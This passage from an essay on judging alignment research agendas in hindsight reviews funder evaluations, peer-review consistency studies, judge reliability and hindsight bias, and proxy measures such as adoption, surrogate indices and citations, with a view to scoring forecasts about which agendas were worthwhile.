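For each case they interviewed the lead researcher and often colleagues, competitors or users of the work, read the funder's documents where they could get them, and analysed citations. Outside experts reviewed the write-ups. Nine judges then rated every case from 0 to 9 on five kinds of benefit: knowledge, research capacity, policy and products, health, and the wider economy. The judges first rated alone, then spent two days discussing the cases they disagreed on most, and rated again. The discussion was meant to clear up factual misunderstandings but not to resolve disagreements about what was valuable. The team used the median ratings.

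All 29 projects had added to knowledge, 23 had informed policy or products, 19 had contributed to better health and 10 had brought economic benefits. Over the 15 to 20 years, basic research had more academic impact and clinical research had more impact on health and policy. Projects that scored well on knowledge were no more likely to score well on wider benefits. Hindsight's method could not have produced that last finding, which requires including projects that had little effect outside the laboratory.

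Retrosight still would not settle a question like the one about agenda X. Its scale was relative, with 9 for the greatest benefit in the set and 1 for the least, so a project's score does not show whether it was worth the money. The judges also rated contributions rather than the difference each project made. One Canadian project got credit for being, "along with many others", part of the research behind a stroke treatment. That is evidence about B₁ (the benefits with the project) but not about B₀ (the benefits without it).

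The team deliberately sampled about as many high-benefit grants as low-benefit ones, whatever their true proportions. So although 23 of the 29 sampled projects informed policy or products, this does not mean that 79% of all 1,347 grants did. Estimating the overall share would require weighting each case by the number of grants it represented.

Of the 28 researchers the team first sampled, 22 agreed to take part, and three of those case studies were never finished. The team found replacements, but ended up with two cases instead of three in the group of small, basic, low-benefit grants. Small projects with few results are also the most likely to leave no record.

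### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small groups who work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after it had made them. He worked largely alone and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

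| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%. This disappointed him at first, but he added that it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large hits.

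The success rate depends heavily on the grants he could not judge. The top two rows contain 11 grants, or 65% of the 17 that received a clear verdict. If all six unclear grants failed, the rate is 48%, and if all six succeeded, it is 74%. Adding the five he left out widens the range to 39–79%. The unclear grants also received 36% of the money, more than any other row.

A forecasting contest would probably void questions about projects with no visible results. If failed projects leave less behind, this would remove more failures than successes and make optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are. Counting these projects as failures is no safer. Sempere was inclined to do so at first, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. It would be better to pick some of these projects at random, investigate them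 thoroughly, and use the results to estimate what happened to the rest.

Sempere's grades also measure success against expectations. The fund had published reasons for its grants, but he found some of them opaque, so he must have reconstructed some of the expectations himself. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected" because the case for its impact looked much the same as it had three years earlier, which could be true of a worthwhile project or a useless one.

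Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000 and did better than expected. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere thought the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, and that this remained uncertain. The grade therefore rests mostly on audience size.

Sempere published two of his evaluations as examples and shared the full set with some of the fund's members. He kept the rest private because his judgements were speculative and a public failing grade could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk. He was probably right, given how little time he had spent on each person. But forecasts can't be scored publicly against evaluations that stay private. A panel could reduce the harm by judging research agendas that involve dozens of people instead of grading individuals.

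### Abandoned and unfunded agendas

The projects in Retrosight and in Sempere's review had all received money, so we can learn from them how funded projects turned out, but not whether the funder chose well. A success rate of 48% would be excellent if the rejected applicants would have managed 10%, and poor if they would have managed 60%.

There is a little evidence about rejected proposals, because a few applicants go ahead with other funding and sometimes another team does the same work later. A funder could also choose by lottery among the proposals it finds hardest to rank. The winners and losers would then be alike on average, and a panel could compare what the two groups did over the next ten years. The comparison would not cover the proposals that the funder rejected outright, which may include the best ones.

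Abandoned agendas are easier to include, since somebody worked on them. Hindsight's leaders defended leaving out failures by saying that failure was hard to define. They noted that the Navaho missile never entered service but was one of the most prolific sources of useful technology. Their example is a good argument for including abandoned projects. A panel would need to include Navaho to count its large benefit, and other cancelled missiles to judge how unusual Navaho was.

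An alignment panel should therefore compile a file on every agenda it samples, whether or not anyone still works on it. It also needs to know why people stopped, because a team that ran out of money in its second year may not have produced even a negative result.

### A panel for agenda X

Suppose that in 2026 the organizers list 40 alignment agendas, of which 30 have funding and 10 applied for it but were turned down. Forecasters give a probability for each, using the question set out earlier with a named alternative in place of agenda Y. For the unfunded agendas, they answer the reverse question of whether people would have been safer if those agendas had received the money. In 2036 the organizers draw nine funded and three unfunded agendas at random, so every forecast has a 30% chance of being scored.

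A researcher spends eight weeks on each of the 12 agendas, interviewing people, collecting documents and writing a file that includes a shorter account of the alternative. The people who worked on the agenda correct factual errors, and two outside experts review the file. The nine judges might be five alignment researchers who worked on none of the agendas in the files and four people from neighbouring fields such as computer security. They do not see the forecasts. They vote alone, meet for two days in January 2037, vote again, and publish the votes with their reasons. Someone also spends two days on each of the other 28 agendas, doing a quick search like Sempere's. If the organizers do the same for the 12 before opening the full files, they can see how often the quick search leads to a different answer.

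With invented but reasonable rates of pay in 2026 dollars, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Files on 12 agendas | 8 weeks each at $4,000 a week | $384,000 |
| Outside reviews | 2 reviewers per file, 2 days each at $1,000 a day | $48,000 |
| Judges | 9 people, 8 days each at $1,000 a day | $72,000 |
| Organizing, travel and publication | Lump sum | $50,000 |
| Quick searches on the other 28 | 2 days each at $800 a day | $45,000 |
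| Total | | $599,000 |

Eight weeks per file may be too little. According to Science|Business' *New report helps inform decisions about how science should be funded* (2011), Retrosight took four years to produce its 29 cases, even with teams in three countries. But much of the work is searching and summarizing, which AI systems may do at very little cost by 2036.

Each full verdict costs about $46,000, excluding the quick searches. That is 0.2% of the $25 million spent on an agenda that employs 20 people for five years at $250,000 a year each, but it is far too much for small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists $875,150 for 21 grantees, and full verdicts on all of them would have cost about $970,000.

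Twelve verdicts are also too few to tell forecasters apart reliably. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example says 0.9 when the true chance is 0.7. Over 12 independent questions, that forecaster would still beat the honest one about a quarter of the time, even if the panel never made a mistake. Reaching the 84 questions in that example would cost about $3.9 million at the same price per verdict. The judges could answer several questions about each file for little extra money, but answers about the same agenda will tend to go the same way, so seven questions on each of 12 agendas provide much less evidence than one question on each of 84.

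## How much a verdict depends on who gives it

The estimate of how many verdicts a forecasting contest needs assumed a panel that never makes a mistake. A second panel of equally good judges might read the same 12 files and disagree with the first about four of them. A forecaster's score would then depend partly on which panel the organizers hired. Evaluator dependence is how much a verdict would change if a different competent person or panel gave it. Measuring it requires paying a second person or panel to judge the same files.

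### Two committees, the same papers

The organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have twice had two separate committees review the same papers. In 2014 they did this with about a tenth of submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran that experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had decided.

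By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found that the two committees disagreed about 23.0% of them. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed about 35.1%. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts 118 papers withdrawn after the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers the figure is 26.6%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

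Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if a narrow yes and a narrow no count as the same answer. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common. That is a bad sign for alignment forecasts if most of the value comes from a few agendas and people mainly want to know which ones.

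A committee can't tell from its own votes whether another committee would agree. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Knowing the work better doesn't eliminate disagreement either. When the 2021 organizers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that agreement would not have proved the committees right, since two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. Seven years after the conference, they compared the reviewers' quality scores with each paper's citation count, on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.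 They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Part of that contrast may come from selection, since accepted papers nearly all had high scores and a narrow range of scores limits how strong any correlation can be. But reviewers were also asked whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers their answers did only a little better, with a correlation of 0.16. The two committees' impact scores correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their quality scores. A panel on agenda X would have to judge something much closer to impact than to quality.

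### Safety researchers judging proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), measured how much alignment researchers agreed about projects that nobody had yet carried out. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have motivated these proposals, and then wrote 135 short new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

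Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and scored again. Baig and colleagues could therefore compare each researcher with the two in the other pair (the held-out researchers), who had judged the same proposals but had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

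The table shows how often they preferred the same one of two proposals written for the same question, leaving out ties.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The rise came from combining two changes, discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgements. Without the confidence filter, discussion lowered agreement slightly. Confident researchers do seem to have benefited from discussion, because simply averaging their scores with their partners' gave only 57%. But the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so even if these were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%.

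Baig and colleagues wanted clean labels for testing AI models, so they filtered further, keeping a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, most of which combined proposals from different questions. The held-out researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of cases. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others did about as well as chance.

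The filters raise agreement mostly by keeping the easy pairs. Suppose that judges agree 95% of the time on 20 obvious pairs and 50% of the time on 80 difficult ones. Their overall agreement is 59%. Removing the difficult pairs raises it to 95% without improving anyone's judgement. This is reasonable in a test for AI models, but a panel on alignment agendas can't leave out the disputed ones, because those are where people most need forecasts. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model could do well by learning the tastes of those two.

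All of these figures describe judgements of proposals, not of results. The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal in the first round, and no experiments to look at. A retrospective panel would have long files and ten years of evidence, and its members should agree more often. The reasons for disagreement give some idea of how much more. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions:

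- In 37%, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work, or was unsure how far it had to answer the question. A good file would prevent most of these.
- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. By 2036 many of those facts should be known.
- In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Waiting does nothing about that.

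The remaining 19% had various other causes.

### How many times as valuable?

Judges who rank research works in the same order can still disagree greatly about how much more valuable one work is than another. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, originally hoped to treat a group's combined estimates of research value as a good guess at the ground truth and have forecasters predict those estimates. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 works in pairs and state how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent an hour or two on the task. The works ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

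The six rankings were fairly similar, but the estimated values were not. One researcher's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, meaning the best work was valued at about 100,000 times the worst, while another's spanned 12.6. If an organizer averages the logarithms of such estimates, the second researcher has about two and a half times as much influence as the first, only because his estimates are more spread out. He defended his range in the comments by multiplying rough ratios for readership, importance and new ideas, which easily gave 11 orders of magnitude. Individual researchers were also inconsistent. One valued a work at 33 times another when he compared the two directly, but his comparisons with the works in between implied 400 times. Sempere decided to look for better ways of collecting the estimates before building any forecasts on them.

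Later that year, Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate how much difference nine grants had made, four years after the funder awarded them. This time he told them more precisely what to estimate, had them use two methods, and held an hour-long discussion. Five of the six used both methods. In 19 of the resulting 45 cases, a researcher's two methods gave 90% ranges for the same grant that did not overlap.

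After the discussion, the ranges from different people mostly overlapped. But ranges overlap easily when one of them is very wide. For a grant to Oxford University, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and everyone else's fit inside it or nearly did. Sempere thought the researchers might have learned the same facts from one another or given in to social pressure, and suggested checking their answers against those of a separate group. TASTE had such a group, and the people who had discussed a proposal agreed with those outside the discussion no more often than chance, unless they were strongly confident. Agreement within one group after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that another group would agree.

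### One agenda, several verdicts

People can agree on most details of a research agenda and still disagree about its value. John Wentworth's agenda rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many minds, human or artificial, learn similar concepts. If any capable system would learn concepts like "tree" and "window", people might be able to find such concepts inside an AI and use them to tell it what they want.

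*Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, formally proves several of Wentworth's results and then criticizes the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth accepted that several key claims lacked theoretical support. One of the three critics later recalled little apparent disagreement with Wentworth when they discussed it, but Wentworth's writing about the agenda was still wildly more optimistic than the critic's own view.

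Another researcher had arrived at the same hope independently, and once questioned Wentworth during a journey of about 36 hours. He concluded that one of the main theorems worked only for an infinite number of variables, which made it useless in the real world, where the number is finite. He called this flaw fatal, but thought somebody could plausibly repair the theorem and wanted to see it done. In a later online discussion, a reader who was usually critical of such theoretical work said Wentworth's was the exception he would like to see funded. Another reader thought theories that didn't account for today's language models were almost certainly useless in practice.

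In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth says he will mostly keep working on foundations until very late, and will get feedback by checking whether the mathematics applies to ordinary physical systems. Someone who thinks the real test is how language models behave would give him little credit for passing his. A panel with people of both views would split over whether the agenda had been worthwhile, and a forecaster who knew their names could predict the split without reading the proofs. The same panel would probably agree on whether the theorem holds for a finite number of variables.

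### What more judges can fix

Let r be the correlation between the scores that two judges independently give to the same agendas. Each judge's score then has a part that all the judges share, with variance r, and a personal part, with variance 1 − r. Averaging the scores of k judges leaves the shared part as it was and reduces the variance of the personal part to (1 − r)/k. The fraction of the average's variance that comes from the shared part is

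r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this fraction the reliability of the average. If r is 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 for one judge, 1/1.8 = 0.56 for the average of five judges, and 4/4.8 = 0.83 for the average of twenty.

The studies above give a rough idea of r. If scores follow bell curves, two judges agree about which of two items is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the 53% agreement in TASTE corresponds to an r of about 0.1. If each NeurIPS committee averaged three reviewers, the correlation of 0.27 between the committees' average impact scores implies an r of 0.11, and the quality scores imply an r of about 0.3.

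| r | Agreement on a pair | Reliability of 5 judges | 9 judges | 20 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher r for the quality scores, 0.50, by fitting a model to all the reviewers' scores. They took this to match the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. But 0.50 is the correlation between single reviewers, and by the formula, averages of three such reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.75. The shortfall may arise because reviewers on the same committee influence one another, which makes them look more reliable than they are. If so, agreement within a committee overstates how much a second committee would agree with it.

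Unreliable verdicts make good forecasters look worse. The correlation between forecasts and verdicts equals the correlation between forecasts and the judges' shared opinion, multiplied by the square root of the verdicts' reliability. If the correlation with the judges' shared opinion is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the organizers will observe a correlation of about 0.46 with twenty judges, 0.37 with five and 0.22 with one. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from luck, at two standard errors, requires about 16 agendas if the verdicts are perfectly reliable, 29 with five judges and 80 with one.

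Adding judges therefore takes more effort but averages out their personal quirks. It does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Suppose everyone on the panel learned the field from the same few papers and overrates agendas that resemble them. Each judge's score is now the sum of the true value, the shared bias and a personal part, with variances of 1, 1 and 8. Two judges still correlate at 2/10 = 0.2 and twenty judges still have a reliability of 0.83, but half of the variance they share is bias.

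Suppose one forecaster knows the true value of every agenda but nothing about the bias, while another knows the bias exactly but not which agendas are valuable. Both forecasters' predictions would correlate at 0.65 with the average of the twenty judges, and at 0.71 with the average of a thousand. Adding more judges from the same field would never reveal which forecaster knew the true values.

### Do the scores measure only agreement with the judges?

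The 2024 LessWrong essay *how do we know that good research is good* distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good because "we all agree it's good". Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent AI, so the essay puts all alignment research in the second category. It compares the field's opinion of itself to Google's PageRank, in which a link from a page that many others link to counts for more. Researchers gain respect when respected researchers praise their work, and then their own praise counts for more. A sceptic could turn this into an argument against any score that depends on a panel:

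1. A forecaster's score depends only on the forecasts and the panel's verdicts.
2. Nobody can check the verdicts against the true value of the agendas.
3. A different competent panel would often have given different verdicts.
4. What competent judges agree on may come from shared training, funding and reputation instead of the truth.
5. So a forecaster can score well by understanding the judges without understanding the agendas.
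6. So the scores measure agreement with the judges, not skill at problem choice.

The first premise is true by construction. The second is too strong, because some alignment work is much easier to evaluate than other work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments, from conceptual research, for which they have to rely much more on argument and judgement. It is easy to check whether a linear probe detects harmful requests better than a sparse autoencoder, and two panels should give the same answer. But an experiment can show that a method works without showing that it matters. The proposals in TASTE were all for empirical research, and the researchers still disagreed about which were worth doing. So the second premise is mostly right for the full question about agenda X, though the panel can check many of the facts its answer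 depends on.

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise, but it helps the sceptic less than one might expect. If the organizers draw the judges at random after forecasting closes, nobody can predict the judges' quirks, so the quirks add noise to everyone's score but give no one a systematic advantage. The quirks become a real weakness only when forecasters know who will judge, as they might in a field this small.

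The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Readers of the LessWrong essay objected that people can reach a consensus by checking arguments. If everyone in a room multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, those who get it wrong will change their answer when somebody shows them the working, whatever that person's reputation. The essay's author accepted the example but doubted that anything like it would work for alignment research. The objector replied that thinking about the actual problem would work there, and that people defer to others when the problem is hard and nobody can read the intermediate results. The objector saw this deference as a failure, not simply as how research proceeds. Both descriptions probably fit parts of the field. In their rubric for TASTE, Baig and colleagues told the researchers to concentrate on questions where an experienced alignment researcher in the area would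 agree with their preferences. That is a sensible way to get usable labels, but it also encourages people to report what they think their colleagues think.

The fifth step follows from the fourth premise, as the forecaster who knew only the bias shows, but the sixth does not follow. Someone can score well without understanding the agendas, but that doesn't mean high scorers generally lack that understanding. If the judges know anything about what makes an agenda valuable, agreeing with them is some evidence of skill. The correlation of 0.22 between scores and citations among rejected papers suggests that reviewers know a little, at least about which work to avoid. The sceptic is right that the scores measure agreement, and a market price on a panel's verdict has the same limitation. How much of that agreement reflects skill depends on how much of the judges' shared opinion is bias, which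 no statistic from a single panel can show. Comparing panels with different biases can at least narrow it down.

### Judges who know how it turned out

By 2036 the judges will know which agendas succeeded. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which is called hindsight bias. In an experiment published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told the outcome judged it more likely, given the circumstances, than those who had not.

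For agenda X, this mostly affects the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Once a method exists, it seems obvious that somebody would have thought of it, so the panel may decide that the agenda made little difference. The panel can partly check this judgment by looking at what other groups were working on at the time. If the file shows that nobody else was within three years of the result, the panel needs a better argument for claiming that someone would have done it anyway.

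Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people thought better of a surgeon's decision to operate when the patient survived, even though the odds at the time were the same. This does no harm when judges are asked how much difference agenda X made, because the outcome is supposed to count. But it can ruin their answers about whether the choice was sensible in 2026. Even if the panel is given no evidence from after that year, it will be hard to find a qualified judge in 2036 who has not heard how interpretability research turned out. It would be better to ask judges in 2026 and seal their answers, although those judges will share the fashions of that year.

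An agenda's success also changes who is available to judge it. Suppose that two schools of alignment research are the same size in 2026, and by 2036 one has grown to five times the size of the other. Each member of the larger school would call that school's main agenda worthwhile with probability 0.8, and each member of the smaller school would do so with probability 0.3. If the organizers drew nine judges at random from the field of 2026, a majority would say yes with probability 0.62. If they drew them from the field of 2036, the probability would be 0.92, even on the same evidence, because the larger school has hired more people. Excluding anyone who worked on the agenda removes only part of this effect, since their students and admirers remain.

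The remedy is to choose judges from rival schools in proportions fixed in 2026, before anyone knows who will win. Judges from rival schools will agree less often, so the organizers will need more of them. If the correlation between judges (r) falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it takes twenty judges to reach the reliability that nine had before. The larger panel is probably worthwhile, because some of the lost agreement was shared bias.

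A rubric fixed in advance deals with disagreements about weights, which made up about a fifth of those in TASTE. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score qualities such as rigour, originality and significance separately, and that the committee agree on how to combine the scores. An alignment panel could do the same with safety benefits, harms and the likely delay if others had done the work. But the researchers in TASTE all used the same rubric and still started at 53%. A rubric can also replace disagreement with shared error. If it gives too little weight to theoretical foundations, all nine judges will undervalue agendas like Wentworth's, and their verdicts will look more reliable.

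Organizers should therefore report each forecaster's score against each judge as well as against the whole panel. Suppose two forecasters both have an average Brier score of 0.20 across judges from three schools. One scores 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 against the three schools, and the other scores 0.08, 0.22 and 0.30. The second forecaster has probably learned what one school likes. But with only 12 agendas, a gap that large could still be luck, so the pattern would have to persist for several rounds before anyone could draw conclusions about the forecaster.

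Separate votes also let a panel estimate how much its verdict depends on who the judges are, without hiring a second panel. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in peer review at ICLR, another machine learning conference, without a two-committee experiment there. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduced the 23.0% disagreement that NeurIPS had measured in 2021. An alignment panel doing the same should use the votes its judges cast before they meet, because after two days together their opinions are no longer independent.

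## Citations, adoption and other stand-ins for value

A full verdict on agenda X would cost about $46,000 and arrive in January 2037. Within a year or two, anyone can count the papers that cite the agenda's work, for almost nothing. Such a proxy measure can replace the outcome only if the agendas that score well on it tend to be the worthwhile ones, and if this stays true once researchers start aiming for high scores. The second condition is harder to meet, just as exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know only until teachers start teaching to the test.

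### How much a proxy can reveal

Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, proposes turning long-term questions back into short-term ones. His long-term example is whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks in fifty years. The proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five. (AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, which leaves almost half a century to run on the long-term question.)

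A proxy can be judged by two numbers. Its sensitivity is the chance that it comes out yes if the long-term answer is yes, and its specificity is the chance that it comes out no if the long-term answer is no. Suppose one alignment agenda in ten is worthwhile, and AI companies adopt 60% of the worthwhile agendas within three years but also 20% of the others. Adoption then has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. Out of 100 agendas, companies adopt 6 worthwhile ones and 18 others, so an adopted agenda has a 25% chance of being worthwhile, compared with about 5% (4 in 76) for an agenda that nobody adopts. Adoption is therefore evidence that an agenda is worthwhile, although three out of four adopted agendas aren't.

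Tereick would have subject experts write the proxy questions and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities. An outsider may be good at estimating probabilities but wouldn't think to ask whether a linear probe still works on disguised requests. The organizers could pay the experts for each question before it resolves, based on how much its answer should reduce uncertainty. In the example, learning about adoption lowers a forecaster's expected Brier penalty on the long-term question from 0.090 to 0.083, so the adoption question isn't worth much. Tereick also suggests paying for questions whose answers would reduce disagreement, which would suit a field where supporters and critics of an agenda rarely say what would change their minds.

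The weak point is that nobody can check forecasters' estimates of the 60% and the 20% until the long-term answer is known. Tereick would therefore reward forecasters partly by comparing their estimates with one another's, so his proxies still depend on a form of peer-based scoring.

### Learning from older cases

Economists estimate such numbers from the past where they can. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single prediction:

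index(s) = E[long-run outcome | early measures = s]

They estimate this average from older cases where both the early measures and the long-run outcome are known, then apply it to new cases where only the early measures are known.

"The Surrogate Index" reports a test of the method on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. The long-run results from one site, Riverside, were set aside, and data from three other sites showed how people's employment, earnings and benefits in the early quarters related to their later employment. Six quarters of early data from Riverside were then enough to come close to the program's actual nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because luck between month 18 and year nine adds noise to the real outcomes but not to the index, which is predicted from the early data.

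Suppose a funder picks 100 of 200 alignment projects at random and gives them extra computing time. Three years later, it checks all 200 projects to see whether outsiders have replicated the main result and whether any AI company has adopted the method.

| After three years | Average long-run value of older projects | Winners of the draw | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50 | 70 |
| Replicated only | 3 | 20 | 15 |
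| Adopted only | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 12 | 20 | 5 |

The average index is 3.90 for the winners and 2.15 for the losers, so the computing time added an estimated 1.75 units of value per project. The funder gets this estimate after three years, without having to decide by intuition how much a replication is worth compared with an adoption.

An index could also resolve forecasts. In the earlier example, the organizers could set the outcome o to 0.25 for every adopted agenda and to 0.053 for every other one. Suppose a forecaster thinks an agenda has a 0.10 chance of being worthwhile and a 0.24 chance of being adopted. She would expect o to average 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.10, which matches her belief that the agenda is worthwhile. If the index is right, she therefore still does best by reporting that belief honestly.

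That requires two assumptions to hold. The first, called surrogacy, is that the program affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that uses clicks to predict sales. If the older advertisements were informative, clicks on them often led to purchases. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks but no sales, and the index wrongly rates it a success. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the shop's website, reduces this error. The second assumption, comparability, is that the same early results lead to the same later ones in old and new cases. When the older data don't record who received the program and the newer data don't record the outcome, no test on those data can show whether the assumptions hold.

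In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared the index's predictions with the real results of nine long-running trials in development economics. They report in their online summary that the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the programs also helped in ways that the early measures missed. The error was no smaller when the index predicted outcomes well in the older data, so a good fit to past cases is weak evidence that a new prediction will be accurate.

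The index can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that early success often attracts further investment, and that the index credits the early success with what that investment achieves. If the older projects with both a replication and an adoption were worth 12 partly because funders then gave them more money, a new project that gets no such money will be worth less than 12.

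For alignment, the main obstacle is the column of long-run values, because the field has no older cases whose long-run value anybody knows.

Researchers still disagree about human feedback, the most widely adopted method the field has produced. Older cases from another field would not be comparable. Hospitals usually adopt a heart drug after trials have shown its effect on patients, whereas an AI company can adopt a training method that nobody has tested for its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

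Organizers could use a random audit in place of older cases. Once the panel has judged 12 agendas drawn at random from 40, the organizers can estimate how the proxies relate to the verdicts and apply the result to the other 28, which are comparable because the draw was random. But 12 cases are enough to estimate only one or two weights, and the resulting index would predict the panel's opinion, including any bias its members share. The index would also come too late for the first round of forecasts, though it could speed up the second.

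### Citations

Some important papers go almost uncited for decades. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured late recognition in 22 million papers in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then divided each intervening year's shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) and added up the results. A paper with no citations until ten years after publication, when it gets 20, scores 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90, while a paper whose citations rise steadily to the same peak scores zero.

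Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data, began to rise sharply only in 2002. Citations to a famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen did so in 1994. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range between such cases and ordinary papers, and took this as evidence against judging papers by their early citations.

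That conclusion is too strong for typical papers. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so the paper in the example, with 90, is rare. For nearly 90% of papers, citations had already fallen sharply from their peak. Citation counts also miss some use. Statisticians relied on principal component analysis long before 2002, mostly without citing Pearson. But late recognition matters more if a few agendas provide most of the value. Among the 1,000 most extreme cases of late recognition, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, and a theoretical alignment agenda might have to wait until another field needs it.

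A more basic problem is that citation counts depend on the size of the field. Suppose 1,000 people work on one agenda and 50 on another, and each person writes two papers a year that each cite ten recent papers from the same agenda. The first agenda collects 20,000 citations a year and the second 1,000, even if they are equally valuable. The usual correction is to compare papers with the average for their field. Here that average is ten citations per paper in both agendas, regardless of how valuable either one is. Corrected citations can show which papers stand out within an agenda, but not whether people should have joined it.

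The same effect appears in the UK's assessments of university research. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) describes earlier work on seven subjects in which citations and reviewers' ratings correlated at about 0.9 when both grew with department size. Without the effect of size, the correlations ranged from about 0.34 to 0.6.

Traag and Waltman also make the best case for citations. For single papers, the correlation with reviewers' ratings in the 2014 assessment was only 0.2 to 0.4, and the NeurIPS reviewers' scores did no better. But many of the errors cancel out across a whole institution's papers. In physics, clinical medicine and public health, citations matched the reviewers' ratings about as well as Traag and Waltman's model suggested the reviewers would agree with themselves. An agenda also consists of many papers, so its total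 citations should be more informative than a single paper's count. However, the comparison makes citations look somewhat better than they are, because some of the 2014 panels could look at citation data when they made their judgements, as Times Higher Education's *The (predicted) results for the 2014 REF are in* (2014) noted.

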